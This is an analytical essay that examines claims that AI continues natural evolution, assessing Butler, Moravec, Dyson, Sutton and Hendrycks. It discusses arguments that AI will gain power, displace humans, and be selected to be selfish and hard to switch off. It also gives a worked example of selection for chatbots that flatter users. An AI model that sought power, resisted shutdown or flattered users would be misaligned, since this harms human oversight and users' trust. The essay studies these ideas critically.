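# Are intelligent machines a continuation of natural evolution?

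## What does it mean to say that machines are products of evolution?

The idea that intelligent machines continue natural evolution is almost as old as the theory of evolution. Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, cites a forecast of machine supremacy from as early as 1863. Its modern proponents usually argue that evolution produced humans, that humans now build artificial intelligence (AI), and that competition among companies and states decides which AI systems survive. They conclude that AI is the next step in the process that led from bacteria to apes.

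That reasoning contains four separate claims, and it is easy to accept one and think one has accepted them all.

1. The origin claim: machines are products of evolution because evolved beings made them.
2. The process claim: machines themselves change by variation, inheritance and selection.
3. The direction claim: evolution tends towards intelligent machines, so their rise is its next stage.
4. The value claim: because machines continue evolution, their rise is good or people should not resist it.

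The origin claim is true but almost uninformative. The process claim is harder to judge because it uses technical terms from biology.

### Natural selection in one example

All babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but only some adults can. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) uses this difference as a test case for theories of evolution. The gene variants that let adults digest lactose are more common in populations with a history of dairy farming, and the farming came before the genetic change.

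In the standard explanation, a few people carried a variant that let them keep digesting lactose after childhood. It did little for them when adults had no milk in their diet. Once people around them kept dairy animals, carriers could get more nourishment from the same herd than non-carriers could, and on average they raised slightly more children. The children inherited the variant, and over many generations it became common.

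In natural selection, heritable variants spread because their bearers leave more descendants. An adaptation is a trait that has spread in this way, as adult milk digestion did among dairying peoples. Fitness is how many copies or descendants a variant leaves compared with its rivals, and does not measure strength or merit. A lineage is a line of descent, from parent to child to grandchild.

Small differences in fitness compound. Suppose carriers raise 2.1 children for every 2.0 that other people raise, a ratio of 1.05. (The figures are invented, and sexual reproduction complicates the real arithmetic.) If *p* is the share of carriers in one generation, their share in the next is

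*p*′ = 1.05*p* / (1.05*p* + 1 − *p*).

A variant that starts in 1% of the population reaches about 57% after 100 generations and more than 99% after 200, even if nobody intends or notices it.

Populations also change through mutation, migration and chance, which biologists call drift. Scott-Phillips and colleagues describe the standard account, in which only selection explains why organisms fit their surroundings so closely.

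### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, which he later reworded. In substance they are:

- Variation: members of a population differ in their traits.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
- Differences in reproductive success: some variants leave more offspring than others.

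Together, these conditions are enough for natural selection in the minimal sense. None of them requires genes, cells or life, so writers have also applied them to languages and tools, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applies them to AI systems. The AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* condenses his argument.

Lewontin's 1970 version required fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that this requirement is too strong, because a population can evolve when a trait is inherited but the reproductive advantage it gave is not. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many offspring its members have.

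Even the improved wording is still imprecise. Godfrey-Smith describes a population of two types, A and B, in which every individual splits into two offspring of its own type. Type A splits every day and type B every two days. Each individual leaves exactly two offspring, so the third condition fails if we only count offspring. Yet after ten days, one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. Speed of copying is also a form of reproductive success, and anyone who applies the conditions to software should count it.

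A different gap concerns heredity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reports an argument by the philosopher Samir Okasha that a trait can be heritable on average and associated with having many offspring without the population changing. This happens if the parents with many offspring are the ones whose offspring do not resemble them. Okasha therefore asks for a direct link between how many offspring a parent has and what those offspring are like. A commercial parallel would be a product that sells in enormous numbers but has no influence on later designs.

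The conditions are otherwise very permissive. Godfrey-Smith points out that offspring need only resemble their parents more than they would by chance, so copying doesn't have to be perfect. New variants don't have to be random, and the conditions can be met whether or not a person does the selecting.

### Who selects, and where the variants come from

Darwin opened the *Origin* with artificial selection, in which people decide which members of a population reproduce. A pigeon fancier does this by letting only certain birds mate. Biologists call a population under such control domesticated. Selection is blind when no agent chooses the winners with a purpose in mind. The ability to digest milk in adulthood spread through blind selection, since nobody chose who would have children in order to spread it. Darwin placed "unconscious selection" between the two, where people favour some animals over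 others and change the breed without planning to.

How variants arise is separate from how they are selected. Mutations are random in the sense that they do not arise because they would be useful. Variation is directed when someone makes a new variant to solve a problem, as when an engineer redraws a wing after studying airflow. Traditional dog breeding combines random mutation with purposeful selection. An engineered gene that escaped from a crop into wild plants would combine directed variation with blind selection, because scientists designed it but no one would decide whether it spread.

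Godfrey-Smith thinks natural selection can act on directed variation, though selection may then explain less of the result. He also thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection is unimportant for theory within biology. Boudry and Friederich accept that both kinds of selection meet Lewontin's conditions, but they say the difference is decisive for predicting which traits selection will produce.

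### How a large language model is made

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers start them at random values. A training program then feeds in a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. The program measures how far these probabilities missed the real text, calculates for each parameter which small change would reduce the error, and makes all the changes at once. In symbols,

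θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L,

where θ is the full set of parameters, L the error, ∇L its slope and η the size of the step. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring method grades the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts likelier. After testing, the company releases the model by copying the finished parameters onto many computers. Some developers also publish the parameters, and outsiders train altered versions of their own. Eventually the developer replaces the model with a successor. The successor may start again from random parameters, although its makers reuse code, data and know-how and sometimes train it on text that the older model wrote.

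Several steps in developing and releasing AI models could count as reproduction. Copying a model's parameters is the most literal example, but identical copies supply no variation. Versions that outsiders have altered look more like offspring. A successor built from fresh parameters inherits methods and data, possibly from several companies. An ordinary training run has no population, because it gradually changes a single set of numbers, without parents or rivals. Anyone who claims that this process is evolutionary has to specify which of these things is the individual that reproduces.

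### Where the four claims part

A beaver's dam satisfies the origin claim, because an evolved animal built it through evolved behaviour, but not the process claim, because dams do not inherit traits from other dams. If a beaver happens to wedge a boulder into the right spot, the dams its offspring build elsewhere will be no stronger. *The gene's-eye view of culture* (Baumard, André and colleagues, 2023) similarly contrasts dams with human technology, since beavers do not build on the dams of earlier generations to create better ones.

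Dog breeds satisfy the process claim because dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and breeders let only some dogs reproduce. Yet no one infers that evolution was directed toward those breeds. Boudry and Friederich observe that breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and some fighting dogs for aggression. The same process gave opposite results because the breeders wanted different things. Natural selection can also explain a lack of change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Darwin's work on plant species that have two forms of flower, an arrangement that encourages crossing between plants. Darwin used natural selection to explain why both forms persist.

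The direction claim could also be true while the value claim is false. Bacteria under steady exposure to antibiotics tend to evolve resistance, reliably enough that doctors plan for it, but hospitals still try to prevent it. People can use a strong natural tendency to predict what will happen and may still have excellent reasons to fight it.

A person can also hold the later claims without the earlier ones. For example, someone might welcome machine successors because they would be wiser or happier than people, and have no opinion about evolution. The value claim is that we should welcome them because they continue evolution, and that inference needs a defence that the biology above doesn't supply.

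### The extended phenotype, and the teaspoon

In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that the products of evolution can include things outside an organism's body. An organism's phenotype is the set of traits that its genes help to produce, such as fur colour or leg length, and Dawkins saw no good reason to count only traits of the body. If a gene affects how a beaver builds its dam, the dam is an effect of that gene, just as the beaver's tail is an effect of other genes.

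Laland and Sterelny (2006) describe the standard explanation, in which selection favoured the gene variants for dam-building over alternatives that have since disappeared. These genes act through the builder's behaviour. *The significance of building behavior in the evolution of animal architecture* explains that the way an animal digs, piles or weaves determines the size, shape and strength of the structure. The genes are still inherited through the animals. In *The Extended Phenotypics Institute*, Dawkins imagines a research centre in 2032 where laboratories studying the genetics of animal artefacts surround a museum of nests and webs. He acknowledges that some would say the laboratories are, strictly speaking, studying the genetics of the builders.

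Baumard and colleagues quote Dawkins's strict test for what counts as part of an organism's extended phenotype. Beaver dams qualify because differences in genes cause differences in dams, and genes that produce good dams outlast genes that produce bad ones. Dawkins said that an architect's buildings do not qualify, because their design makes the architect's gene variants no more or less likely to spread. By the same test, a language model is not part of its engineers' extended phenotype.

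Baumard and colleagues think the test is too narrow. Bowerbirds, which build decorated structures to attract mates, now use plastic chips, coins and rifle shells. A gene for using plastic chips cannot have spread in so short a time, but it would be odd to say that a bower containing them is not an extended phenotype. In their view, genes can build a flexible mind with general goals, such as attracting mates or gaining status, without specifying how to achieve them. They therefore count cosmetics, religious rituals and political constitutions as human extended phenotypes. André, Baumard and Boyer (2023), in *Cultural evolution from the producers' standpoint*, add the condition that people should be motivated to produce such things only when doing so eventually benefits their own biological fitness, counting effects on relatives.

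An AI system could meet this looser standard, since the people who build one gain income and status. But the teaspoon could meet it too, since people used their flexible minds to devise it for the old purpose of eating. The strict standard excludes both, so neither standard gives intelligent machines a special place in evolution.

The origin claim requires only that an evolved being made the thing, which is even less than the loose test requires. Organisms have many effects that are not adaptations. *An introduction to niche construction theory* mentions seabird droppings that turn island scrub into grassland, and notes that a beaver's dung might also matter to evolution. Still, the origin claim has a reasonable basis. Boudry and Friederich remark that the chain of designers behind any designed intelligence would almost certainly begin with natural selection, the only known natural mechanism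 that creates functional complexity. That is a good answer to someone who thinks machines stand outside nature, but it does not establish how machines will change from now on.

Unlike a teaspoon, a language model takes in a great deal from its makers, because it learns from text that people wrote. A defender of the analogy might fairly raise this as an objection, but it concerns inheritance, so it belongs to the process claim.

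### What evidence would bear on each claim

The origin claim needs no further evidence, because people evolved and people build the machines. Only Dawkins's strict version would need more, namely genetic data showing that certain variants spread because their carriers built a certain technology. No such data can exist yet for AI, since today's kind of chatbot is less than one human generation old.

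Testing the process claim requires records of descent. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) argues that modern AI already has the ingredients for evolution: people can copy models, the models vary, and users and developers are more likely to reuse the variants that perform well. To test this, a researcher would define what counts as an individual, trace which traits pass from one model to its descendants, and check whether the traits of frequently copied models become more common. Such work is feasible for artefacts. In *The evolution of an ancient technology*, Buckley and Boudot (2017) reconstructed lineages of weaving looms across East and Southeast Asia and found branching, hybrids, long periods without change in some lines and rapid change in others. A pattern of descent does not show who did the selecting, so researchers also need evidence of who kept or dropped a design and what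 they were trying to achieve.

A single history that ends in intelligent machines would be weak evidence that evolution has a direction, because any history would have led to some outcome. Better evidence would be the same trend in many independent lineages, with a mechanism to explain it. Boudry and Friederich complain that many older forecasts relied instead on an outdated picture in which selection drives life towards perfection. Even a modest claim about direction is hard to state precisely. *Complexity and technological evolution* finds at least five versions in the literature of the common belief that technology grows more complex over time, and they require different kinds of evidence.

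To judge the value claim, we should consider whether the machines would have lives that matter to them, what would happen to the people they displaced, and whether those people had agreed to it. Fossils, family trees and sales records could not establish the claim.

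## Who has argued that machines continue evolution, and how do the arguments run?

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, predicted the supremacy of machines in a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He had read Darwin's *Origin of Species* and had already defended it in the same paper. Many later versions of the idea follow the outline of his letter, "Darwin among the Machines", which appears in his *Canterbury Pieces*.

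### Butler's two theories of machines

Butler signed the letter "Cellarius" and began with the lever, which he took to be the ancestor of all machines. He then traced their development up to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day.

1. Machines have developed from a few simple ancestors, much faster than animals and plants did.
2. Usefulness to people has played the part among machines that natural selection played among living things.
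3. People keep giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, and this ability will do for machines what intellect did for humans.
4. Therefore machines will in time rule the Earth, and people will be to them what horses and dogs are to people.

This combines the process claim with the direction claim. As evidence for the process claim, Butler's comic letter describes the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe. On early pipes the knob was broad and flat, so that a hot pipe could rest on a table without marking it. Later makers kept the knob but made it too small to do the job. A useless leftover is good evidence of heredity, because someone designing a pipe from scratch would have no reason to include it. Butler also noticed that such leftovers are rarer in machines than in animals, and explained that human selection acts faster than natural selection. In his account,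 machines are like domesticated animals, since people decide which designs multiply.

The letter is weakest on reproduction. Butler admits that machines depend on people "for even the continuance of their species", and only guesses that they will develop reproductive organs, on the grounds that people would like them to. Until then, he says, the interests of the two races are inseparable, and he expects the machines to treat people kindly. He then demands that people destroy every machine at once, and says that any objection that this is impossible proves our servitude has already begun. So Butler's first version of the argument predicts that machines will triumph but rejects the value claim.

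Two years later, Butler argued the opposite in "Lucubratio Ebria", which describes machines as extra limbs. An ape that picked up a stick had lengthened its arm, and he counts every later tool or machine, from the umbrella to the railway train, as a limb outside the body. He argues that people, unlike animals, can plan their new limbs, and that natural selection preserved the ones our ancestors added. He therefore calls it a mistake to treat machines as animals and expect them to defeat us. Butler was himself the "previous correspondent" he blames for this mistake.

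In Butler's second theory, evolution continues in people. He argues that it has gone furthest in the rich, because a man who commands a thousand horsepower is more highly organised than a man who commands one, though he adds that this does not make the richer man better. The theory resembles the extended phenotype, which Dawkins described a century later. It is a version of the origin claim in which machines do not replace people.

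Butler seems to have been happy to pursue both theories. An enlarged version of the Cellarius letter appeared in London on 1 July 1865, according to his prefaces to *Erewhon*, and the article on limbs appeared in Christchurch on 29 July. The theories differ on whether what evolves is the machine or the person together with the machine. A machine that spread while leaving its users worse off would help to decide between them. Such a machine ought to disappear if machines are limbs, because its users would drop it or lose out to people without it, but it could flourish if machines form lineages of their own.

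### The Book of the Machines

Butler worked both theories into *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its machines. The narrator translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do it. The treatise answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce without human help. Red clover cannot set seed unless bumblebees carry its pollen, yet no one concludes that clover has no reproductive system, so needing help does not show that steam engines lack one. This is a good reply to that objection, and Lewontin's conditions do not specify who must do the copying. But engineers, unlike bees, may well redesign what they help to reproduce.

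The treatise also contains an argument from competition. Machines cannot fight one another, so people do it for them, and anyone who fails to adopt the better machine falls behind rivals who do. A machine could therefore spread even if all its users would have been better off without it, because each person gains by adopting it when everyone else has. Hendrycks and others now make much the same argument about companies and AI.

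In the novel, an opponent puts forward the limb theory and loses the argument. The Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. They choose that cut-off after arguing for years about whether to spare a mangle used by washerwomen.

It is unclear how much of this Butler believed. Some reviewers thought he was ridiculing Darwin, but he denied it in the preface to the second edition. He said the machine chapters were an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a different book that he declined to name. He took the limb theory more seriously. In 1901 he wrote that it had led him to the theory in his later book *Life and Habit*, which he still considered sound.

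### Moravec and the genetic takeover

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in earnest that machines continue evolution. His main analogy comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that the first things on Earth to inherit traits were clay crystals, which copied irregularities in their structure as they grew. In his account, some clays made organic molecules that helped them spread. Some of these molecules eventually became better at copying than the clay was, and life carried on without it. Cairns-Smith called this a genetic takeover, meaning that one carrier of heredity had replaced another.

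Moravec thought that a similar takeover was under way. Genes built human brains, and brains made culture possible, so people now inherit a great deal from one another without any change in their genes. Culture still needs human bodies to carry it. But machines do more of the work of maintaining it every year, and Moravec expected them eventually to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. From that point culture could continue without people. He compared the machines to grown children and humanity to ageing parents who fade away. (He also thought that people might join the machines by transferring their minds into them.)

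The argument includes the direction claim and a version of the process claim in which culture is inherited. The comparison with children implies the value claim, since parents normally hope their children will outlive them.

The analogy supports Moravec's argument less than it appears to. The clay theory is speculative, and even if it is right, one case shows only that a carrier of heredity can be replaced, not how often this happens. The two takeovers also differ in what survives. In Cairns-Smith's account, the clay was more like scaffolding and did not pass its own pattern on to the molecules that displaced it, whereas Moravec's machines would inherit what people know. Large language models, which learn from human writing, fit this part of his picture much better than any machine of 1988 did. But they do not yet meet his condition for a completed takeover, which is that the machines can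 keep themselves going without us.

### Dyson and evolution inside computers

The historian of technology George Dyson borrowed Butler's title for *Darwin among the Machines* (1997). According to Utopia or Dystopia's *The Kingdom of Machines*, the book tried to place the digital revolution within the long history of humans and evolution. Butler and Moravec wrote mainly about machines as bodies that people build, while Dyson was more interested in code and in networks where intelligence might develop without anyone designing it.

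One of his central cases is the work of Nils Aall Barricelli, a mathematician who used an early computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1953. Barricelli filled part of its memory with numbers and gave them simple rules for copying themselves into neighbouring positions. When two numbers landed in the same place, another rule determined the result, which was sometimes a new number. Groups of numbers emerged that could only copy themselves together. Barricelli compared them to symbiotic organisms, whose separate lineages come to depend on each other.

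Dyson's reasoning can be put as three premises: self-copying code can evolve, whatever it runs on; computer networks give code a place to multiply, vary and combine; and intelligence can arise from many simple parts that are not intelligent themselves. He concluded that a global intelligence could evolve in the networks, with people helping it along for their own reasons. This argument combines the most literal form of the process claim with a direction claim. He was ambivalent about the value claim, writing that he was on nature's side but suspected that nature was on the side of the machines.

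Barricelli's numbers support the premise that code can evolve, because they copied themselves and changed without anyone choosing which ones survived. But they did not become intelligent, and the networks differ from them in important ways. Programmers write most commercial software on purpose, and a program usually spreads because somebody chose to install it.

More recent authors sometimes overlook this gap. In the Long Now Foundation's summary (2025), the theorist Benjamin Bratton holds that our planet evolved us, and we in turn "evolved a stack of technologies". Here "evolved" covers two different processes, natural selection in our case and largely engineering in the case of technology, so the summary supports only the origin claim.

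### Sutton's four ages of the universe

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is the most prominent living defender of the idea that machines continue evolution. He helped to found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. He explained his position in full in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he made one argument about the history of the universe and another about power.

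In Sutton's historical argument, the universe has passed through four great stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. Sutton calls people, animals and plants "replicators" because they come about through copying. Parents can make a new intelligent being without understanding how intelligence works, but he says designers will understand the intelligence they make, so they can change it in new ways and much faster. Once designed beings can themselves design, he says, "everything will be done by design and construction rather than by replication".

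Sutton had been working on this idea for years. His older slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, include a timeline from the Big Bang to superintelligence, with the first replicators appearing 3.7 billion years ago, language 100,000 years ago and computers 70 years ago. He called the earlier part of life's history the "Age of Replicators" and the latest part the "Age of Design", naming each after the kind of thing most prominent in it.

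He also argued that design should win because it can escape what mathematicians call local minima. Natural selection changes organisms in small steps, and each step has to work. It can get stuck with an arrangement that no small step improves, even when a very different one would be better. In the human eye, for instance, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. An engineer could avoid the blind spot by putting the fibres behind the cells.

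This is a direction claim, but no single process runs through the series. Gravity and chemistry produced the early stages, natural selection produced living things, and design produces machines. Stars do not inherit anything from dust, and planets do not compete to leave descendants. The stages are connected only in that each made the next one possible. That is a kind of continuity, but it involves no shared process, so we cannot use it to predict how machines will change or behave.

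The other problem is that we know of only one such history, and it is the one that produced us. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines that life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it begins, before anyone there can think about their origins. Observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken rise from simple life to intelligence, just as we do. So we cannot infer from the record of past stages that the next one was bound to happen.

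### Does design replace replication?

If machines will come from design rather than copying, as Sutton says, then natural selection does not extend to them, and the process claim is false of the future he describes. In his account, the continuity is that the universe keeps producing new kinds of things.

The British astronomer Martin Rees describes the break from natural selection more explicitly. He expects later changes in intelligent beings to come from "secular intelligent design", a phrase adapted from creationism. These changes could come far faster than Darwinian ones because technology would set their pace. Rees argues that natural selection favoured aggression as well as intelligence, but that designed minds need not be aggressive because they would not have the same history. This inference is cautious, and the break alone supports nothing stronger, since a designer might make an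 aggressive machine on purpose.

Sutton and Rees may both be too quick to announce the end of replication. Elsewhere in the interview with Patel, Sutton asks whether an AI with spare computing power should "spawn off a copy of yourself" to study something on the other side of the planet. He worries that when the original reabsorbs the copy's knowledge, it could also take in viruses or hidden goals. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* in 2026, he predicted that intelligent robots will not learn from scratch, because people will copy an experienced robot and let the copy keep learning.

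Those copies would inherit what the original had learned, then diverge as they learned more. If people or machines copied some of them more often than others, the population would meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Design would make their variation directed, but natural selection can act on directed variation too. The psychologist Susan Blackmore (2017), in *Edge question 2017*, goes further and says that design will follow wherever a replicator is in a suitable environment. She means the appearance of design, as in an eye or a wing, which needs no designer.

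Sutton's definition of design is also in tension with his account of what works in AI. He says that designers understand what they make. Yet his older slides distinguish design from "meta-design", in which people choose only general principles and let computation and data determine the rest, and he reads the field's history as showing that meta-design wins in the long run. If so, the makers of the most successful machines will not understand them in detail, and by that test the machines will be more like children than buildings.

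One of his own algorithms, continual backprop, borrows from Darwin. It keeps adding units with random settings to a neural network, and training then shows which ones are useful. This provides random variation and a kind of selection. But the new units do not copy the successful ones, so the method lacks heredity and does not count as evolution in Lewontin's sense.

### The argument that succession is inevitable

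Sutton's other argument concerns succession, the replacement of humans by machines as the beings that hold most power on Earth. It has four premises.

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
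4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He gave the same four premises in a speech in Shanghai that month. *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), the Shanghai Municipal Government's account of the speech, reports him as saying that power flows naturally to the most intelligent agents. Patel accepted all four premises, though they are not equally strong.

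**No one is in charge.** This is clearly true, but the argument depends on the stronger claim that nobody will be able to stop the technology. Governments that agree on very little have sometimes restricted a particular thing, as in 1987, when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Sutton gives a better reason in the older slides, where he says that AI offers too much value to too many independent actors for a ban to hold. AI is harder to restrict than the ozone-destroying chemicals, which had affordable substitutes and which no army depended on. Still, this is a judgement about incentives and enforcement, and a determined group of governments could change both.

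**Researchers will understand intelligence.** Sutton argues that people are biological machines, so science will eventually reverse-engineer them. This is reasonable, but succession does not require it. People could use meta-design to build machines more capable than themselves and never understand the result. If researchers never understood intelligence, the argument about power could still hold, but the "age of design" would lack the understanding that was supposed to define it.

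The slides are also less certain than the recent talks. In them, Sutton says human-level AI is not inevitable, because we might destroy ourselves first, and gives it about a 90% chance of happening. He puts the chance of its arriving by 2030 at 25%, and by 2040 at 50%. These dates may be too late, since he projected in the same slides that a computer would become world champion at Go in 2025, and the program AlphaGo beat one of the best human players in 2016. Still, "very probably" is a weaker conclusion than "inevitably". If each of the four premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

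**Progress will not stop at the human level.** This is the strongest of the four. Evolved brains had to be made of living cells and fit inside a skull, but engineers face neither limit. In the interview, Patel points out that AlphaGo was already better than any human player when a later program, AlphaZero, surpassed it. A worldwide agreement might hold progress at the human level, but that again depends on whether governments can coordinate.

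**Power goes to the most intelligent.** This premise is the most open to dispute. The best evidence for it is our own species, which controls the fate of stronger and faster animals largely because it can think, talk and plan. Among humans, the link between intelligence and power is much weaker. The most intelligent people do not generally run countries, and the people who do rely on allies, money, armies and laws. Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Power also depends on the other parts of that ability and on the goals themselves. For example, a highly intelligent machine whose only goal was to serve its owner would make the owner powerful.

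Sutton's conclusion allows for this because it includes "augmented humans", but that also makes it much less dramatic. It would be true of a world run by people with extremely capable AI tools, as in Butler's picture of the thousand-horsepower man, whose machines are his limbs. Only the other half of the conclusion resembles the world of Cellarius.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president, raised a different objection after a 2023 talk by Sutton. He said that history contains "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, according to Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* This is doubtful, since the first people to settle New Zealand wiped out the moa, a family of giant flightless birds, within a few centuries. The objection also misses Sutton's premise, which concerns power, not extermination. Horses, for example, survive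 in large numbers but have very little say in what happens to them. Sutton nonetheless agreed with the remark and said that he was looking for arrangements that avoid dominance. But if such arrangements are possible, power does not automatically go to the most intelligent, and laws and institutions can affect who holds it.

### Where natural selection comes in

Sutton doesn't mention reproduction or inheritance in any of his four premises. A single machine that never copied itself could fulfil his prediction by continuing to gain resources. The success of the most intelligent agents is selection only in a loose sense, because gaining power is not the same as leaving descendants. Competition between companies and states helps explain why AI development might be hard to stop, but Sutton needs only rivals who respond to incentives, which they could do even if nothing about AI were inherited.

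Proof that AI development is nothing like Darwinian evolution would refute Butler's letter and much of Dyson's argument, but not Sutton's argument about power. Sutton also cannot use the success of evolutionary theory as evidence for that argument, which has to rest on what we know about politics, engineering and intelligence.

Sutton appeals to evolution again when he explains how people ought to feel about AI. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk from February 2026, he suggests that we can see AI as an "inevitable" stage in how the universe develops, and that if we do, we should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. Here he infers the value claim directly from the direction claim. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports an even bolder version, in which creating machines that design new things is part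 of humanity's role in the universe. But a sequence of dust, stars and living things can't give humanity a role, because a role needs someone to assign it.

Sutton was more careful with Patel, saying that succession could turn out well or badly, that change should be voluntary, and that whether we regard the machines as our offspring is up to us. Whether people should welcome such successors then depends on what the machines would be like and how they would treat us, and Sutton's four ages do not help us judge either.

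## Does AI development meet the conditions for natural selection?

Sutton's prediction that machines will gain power doesn't depend on natural selection, but a better-known warning by Hendrycks does. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI systems will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, and he infers that the most successful systems will be selfish. That inference requires the conditions to hold, and it also depends on the kind of selection at work.

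### The case that they do

Hendrycks expects variation because he expects many AI agents rather than a single one that takes over everything. Companies, armies and private users have different needs, so they will adapt general systems to suit them. The resulting agents will differ in their goals, knowledge and planning ability.

He calls heredity "retention", meaning that each version resembles the one before it. Copying or altering a model's parameters produces retention, and he thinks reusing old designs, data and training tasks in a model built from scratch does too.

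On fitness, he thinks some systems will clearly spread more than others, including both useful systems and ones that only seem useful. He also argues that a system built so deeply into daily operations that switching it off would be inconvenient is more likely to last than one that is easy to switch off. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument more briefly.

His most detailed example from outside biology is the web browser. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator could show only simple pages. As the web became more complicated, browsers gained tabs, video and pop-up blockers, and people downloaded the ones that handled it best. Internet Explorer had an advantage because Microsoft stopped users from removing it, but it worked badly with newer sites and people stopped using it. Microsoft retired it in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying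 technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design has spread to a rival's product.

The browser example fits the conditions fairly well, but it mixes two kinds of success. A download adds another copy of an existing browser, whereas Edge is a new browser that inherited something from Chrome. Much of the change also happened within individual browsers. When Google's engineers add a feature to Chrome, it changes without any browser leaving more descendants than another.

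Hendrycks also argues that "retention does not require reproduction". He points out that ideas have nothing like chromosomes, yet modern chemistry still descends in many ways from alchemy. He is right that nothing has to make exact copies, but the standard versions of the conditions all refer to offspring, and a textbook by Mark Ridley that Godfrey-Smith quotes lists reproduction as a separate condition. The practical reason is that fitness is a count of descendants, and counting them requires first deciding which later systems descend from which earlier ones. If every new model inherited something from every earlier model, much would be retained, but models of the same age would all have the same number of descendants, whatever their traits.

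### The Price equation

Hendrycks says that the Price equation formally justifies each of the three conditions. The geneticist George Price published it in 1970. It splits the change in a population's average into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

- z is the value of some trait in one member of the population, and z̄ is the population's average.
- Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
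- w is a member's fitness, here the number of descendants it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if members with a high z tend to leave more descendants, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.
- Δz is the difference between a member's own value and the average value among its descendants.
- E(wΔz) is the average of w times Δz over the whole population, so a parent with many descendants counts for more.

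The covariance part is the selection term. The other part is the transmission term, which covers any change in the trait between parent and descendant.

Suppose three chatbots flatter their users in 20%, 50% and 80% of answers, an average of 50%, and leave 1, 2 and 3 descendants respectively. If each descendant flatters as often as its parent, the next generation has one model at 20%, two at 50% and three at 80%, and the average rises to 60%.

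The equation gives the same answer. Average fitness is 2. The covariance is the average of w times z, minus the product of the two averages:

Cov(w, z) = (20 + 100 + 240)/3 − 2 × 50 = 20.

Dividing by 2 gives a selection term of 10 points. The transmission term is zero because nothing changed between parent and descendant.

Now suppose that developers dislike the flattery and halve it in every descendant. The six new models flatter in 10%, 25%, 25%, 40%, 40% and 40% of answers, and the average is 30%. The selection term is still +10, since the same parents left the same numbers of descendants. The transmission term is

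E(wΔz)/w̄ = [(−10 − 50 − 120)/3]/2 = −30.

Together they add up to −20 percentage points, which lowers the average from 50% to 30%. Flattery became rarer even though the flatterers out-reproduced their rivals as much as before.

Selection can also be strong without changing the average. If users preferred moderate flattery, and the three models left 1, 4 and 1 descendants, the covariance would be zero. The middle type would become more common and both extremes less common, but the average would remain 50%.

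The equation holds in all these cases because it follows from arithmetic alone. The average of the new generation is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old average z̄ and substituting Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − w̄z̄ gives the Price equation. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes it as notation for splitting up change, and *Direct From Darwin* (2026) calls it "foundational, albeit tautological". The fact that AI development obeys the equation is therefore not evidence for the process claim, because any population obeys it if we can match its later members to its earlier ones.

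The equation also doesn't specify who selects, or why. In *The Nature of Selection* (1995), which he wrote around 1971 but did not publish himself, Price looked for one definition of selection that would cover genetics, chemistry, language and business, and he deliberately left out preferences and decisions. One of his examples is taking a single book from a bookcase, where the chosen book has one successor and the others have none. Another is Mussorgsky deciding which paintings in an exhibition to write music about. Hendrycks cites the equation to show that Darwinian principles extend beyond biology. They do under Price's definition, but that definition is broad enough to include choosing a book.

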